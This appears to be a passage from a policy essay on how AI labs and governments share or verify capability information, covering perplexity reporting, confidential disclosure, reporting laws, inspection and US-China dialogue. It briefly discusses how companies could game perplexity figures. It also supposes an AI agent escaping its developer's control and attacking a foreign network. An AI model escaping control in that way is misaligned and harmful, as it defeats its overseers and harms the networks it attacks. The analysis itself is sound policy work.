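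### OpenAI's proposal for a shared measure

Rivals could compare themselves more easily if they all published the same measurement. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed one and released OpenAI's own figures. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The model reads a passage it has not seen before and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and

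perplexity = e^(average loss per token).

Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they will not cross until they can better understand and monitor AI. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1 in 10 has a perplexity of 10, and lower perplexity is better. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify that.

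Perplexity has an important advantage for correcting estimates because a company can measure it long before releasing a model. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that OpenAI's graph included an internal model more advanced than GPT-6.2.

But perplexity leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining, including through reinforcement learning, which rewards it for succeeding at practice tasks. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capability. Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI's pretraining results hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A competitor who had seen only those results would have thought OpenAI was making no progress, though its models were improving greatly. In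 *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated that, among open-weight reasoning models, those with the same perplexity still improved about half as fast as the best models.

Comparing perplexity across companies is also difficult, because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 500. If one company splits the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 200, the average losses per token are 2 and 2.5, and the perplexities are about 7.4 and 12.2. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would solve this, but the companies would also have to use the same passages. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think an independent organisation could put together a shared set fairly easily.

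The greater worry is that companies could cheat when they report perplexity. A model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity, because it would give some correct tokens a probability of zero, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, though perhaps not subtler ones. If perplexity determined who had to slow down, companies would want to look weaker than they are, and rivals who believed the figures would underestimate them. Companies that used perplexity to impress investors could train on the test passages to look stronger.

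Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He published the company's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Companies could also spend a pause discovering better training methods to use once it ended. Larsen and colleagues add that spies could steal those methods, or a company could break the agreement and catch up very quickly. Rivals would then have to guess how much unused progress each company had made, and could overestimate that too.

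Still, two competitors had exchanged internal figures within 12 days, without a law or treaty. Each could now see whether the other was speeding up, but not exactly who was ahead.

### Telling the government first

Sometimes even the result is too dangerous to publish in full. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government before the public, and did not disclose the affected algorithms, the methods used to find the weaknesses or the exact dates of the discoveries.

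The companies made the announcement partly to calm people. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that had unsettled markets. The companies said that the public faced no immediate threat and that the newer post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers, were not affected. They also promised stronger safeguards on their commercial and internal models, as reported in AsiaOne's *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks* (2026).

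A foreign government has good reason to believe that the weaknesses exist, because both companies are moving their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than planned. They probably wouldn't do that just to support a bluff. But the government can't tell whether the discovery is a modest mathematical advance or something close to a practical attack. Without dates, it also can't work out how long the companies have had models this capable. It could therefore badly overestimate or underestimate the companies' capabilities.

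The statement gives rivals some help as well. They now know that AI can find such weaknesses, that the flaws lie in the underlying mathematics, and that they should look at the older systems. They also know that two teams succeeded independently, so a third probably could.

Confidential reporting protects defenders, and in Ding's model a confidential channel makes rivals less likely to speed up. But it can't correct the estimate of a government that doesn't receive the reports. To the Chinese government, the US government appears to have held a code-breaking secret for an unknown length of time. Americans have similar grounds for concern about the Chinese law that requires companies to report software flaws to the state first.

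However, confidential reports can correct a government's estimate of its own country's AI capabilities. A briefing from OpenAI or Anthropic about its internal models could stop American officials from thinking that China is closer than it is, without revealing anything to China.

### Reporting laws in California and the European Union

Two laws make some of these reports compulsory. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety framework and to release a report with each new frontier model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

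The law makes public reports somewhat more believable, because it forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. But developers may redact trade secrets and anything whose release would endanger security, and the summaries about internal models are not public. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. If Kaplan's figures cover all stages of training, most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall below that threshold.

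The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. The Commission can therefore learn about a model before its release. Developers of such models must also test them, report serious incidents and provide technical documents on request. But most of these duties begin when a company puts a model on the European market, and lawyers disagree about how far the duties apply to models that a company uses only internally.

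Neither law was written to correct a rival's estimate. Regulators receive most of the useful information and must protect it, so a company in Beijing or San Francisco learns little about its competitors' unreleased models. Regulators also learn mainly about risks and incidents, which are an unreliable guide to capability because a weak model with poor safeguards can cause more incidents than a strong one.

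### Coe and Vaynman on inspection

Rival states could inspect each other instead of relying on published reports, but they seldom have. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that this is because an inspection thorough enough to show that a state is keeping an agreement may also help an enemy attack it or copy its weapons. An agreement is possible only if the inspecting state needs no more transparency than the inspected state can safely allow. Otherwise, the two may both prefer an agreement to an arms race and still fail to reach one.

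Coe and Vaynman find this problem in the arms competition between the world wars, in the Cold War and in Iraq after 1991. Iraq destroyed most of its banned weapons in 1991 but kept obstructing United Nations inspectors, partly because Saddam Hussein feared they would help his enemies find and kill him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he still had banned weapons, and that inference contributed to the overestimate that preceded the 2003 invasion.

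The same trade-off applied to Soviet missiles. Inspectors could have ended the missile gap scare in 1960 by confirming that the Soviet Union had only four launchers, but they would also have revealed exactly where American bombers could find those launchers. Agreement became easier once satellites could count launchers without inspectors entering the country and both sides had too many missiles for a surprise attack to destroy. The first treaty limiting strategic missiles, in 1972, relied on satellites and other remote surveillance.

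AI is a difficult case because an inspector who examined a training run closely enough to judge the resulting model might also learn how to train one. Inspectors could also help spies steal a model's files, or reveal which data centre a saboteur should attack. METR's audit had a mild version of this problem, because Anthropic thought the evidence that best supported METR's conclusions would also help competitors most. AI's military and civilian uses look alike, and it is widespread in the economy. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that agreements are hardest to reach when a technology has both of these features.

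### What could a foreign rival verify today?

A foreign government can already check some things without trusting anyone. It can run open-weight models and test any closed ones it can access. It can estimate the size of large data centres from satellite images and electricity use. It can also check demonstrations. For example, an American company could prove that it can break a type of encryption, without revealing its method, by decrypting a message that the foreign government had encrypted for the purpose. But that would show only that the company's models were at least that strong, and would probably cause more alarm.

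A developer cannot yet show a rival that it has no stronger internal model, but it could try to account for all the computing that could have trained one. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips occasionally save a record of the model they are training. The developer would keep a log of each training run, and inspectors would repeat small parts of the run to confirm that the log matched the chips' records. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes six methods that could back each other up, including security features in chips, separate monitoring devices and protection for whistleblowers. Engineers have not yet built or thoroughly tested some of the technology.

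Such a system would have to track nearly every chip. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second each, a realistic rate for an Nvidia H100, 100,000 chips could carry out 10^26 operations in about 29 days. That is more computing than Anthropic used to train most of its 2026 models, but 100,000 chips are only 0.5% of the 20.2 million frontier chips that Epoch AI counted worldwide. A hidden project would also need computing for experiments, which would give inspectors more to find. But as training becomes more efficient, such a project would need fewer chips.

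Even a complete count of chips wouldn't show how well a rival uses them. For that, a government would need evidence about the rival's training methods, which the rival has the most reason to hide.

### The case for secrecy

The most valuable thing a competitor can learn is often that an approach works, as DeepSeek may have learned from OpenAI's o1. Pachocki's graph contains no methods, but competitors can learn from it that improvements in pretraining are again producing large gains. A company that had been spending its money elsewhere can now move it into pretraining.

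If only American companies reveal their internal progress, China gets a better estimate of the United States while Americans still have to guess about China. Chinese developers who had underestimated American models would have a reason to speed up, and any who had overestimated them and were about to give up might keep going. In some models of AI races, rivals who learn that they are nearly level also take more risks. Every auditor or official who learns a secret is another person for spies to target. Publishing a cryptographic attack before people have replaced the old systems would endanger almost everyone.

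These arguments for secrecy are convincing when applied to attack methods and training details. They are weaker for overall results, which usually become public within months, when a company releases the model. A few months could matter a great deal if self-improving AI turns a small lead into a permanent one. But a government that believes this is also the most likely to react dangerously to an exaggerated report of its rival's progress, so secrecy also becomes riskier in that case.

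Secrecy does not keep a rival from forming an estimate either. Soviet secrecy about missiles may have deterred an attack for a while, but it also helped the advocates of a faster American build-up. Looking strong may benefit a company or country today, but it could also lead to a stronger competitor later.

One-sided disclosure is risky, though OpenAI's example shows that going first can prompt a reply. Both companies are American, and their leaders had already supported slowing down together, so the example is weak evidence of how a Chinese company would respond. Disclosing in stages would be more cautious, with each side releasing a little more only after the other has done the same.

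Companies also have a commercial interest in deciding what counts as dangerous to reveal. Anthropic chose the redactions in METR's audit, and outsiders can't judge how many of them were necessary. An independent referee with access to the full text could decide that, and require companies to release some of the evidence once it was too old to help a competitor.

### What the United States and China have agreed

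The Chinese and US governments began to discuss AI risks more formally in 2026. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described exchanges between their negotiators shortly before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September. During the visit, the two sides agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to the official texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Neither quoted passage mentions sharing test results or information about internal models. Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that China's one-page statement contained few details.

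The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went a little further on 10 November, saying that the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that he expected the countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Nine days later in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They discussed superintelligence but did not agree on a definition. The United States had tightened restrictions on chip exports to China just before the meeting.

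An incident channel could correct one kind of overestimate. If an AI agent escaped its developer's control and attacked a foreign network, the victim might take it for a deliberate attack by a powerful secret weapon. A quick, honest explanation through the channel could correct that mistake, if the victim believed it. The channel would help much less with ordinary misjudgements of a rival's progress, which don't begin with an incident.

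Exchanging testing practices could help more. If American and Chinese testers ran the same tests on the same released models, they could compare scores and look for the cause of any difference. An official who had seen testers from his own country reproduce a foreign result would have less reason to dismiss the next one as propaganda. Neither side would have to reveal an internal model or a training method, so the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe would be mild. Joint tests of internal models would correct larger errors, but each government would first have to persuade its companies to give the other's testers access to those models.
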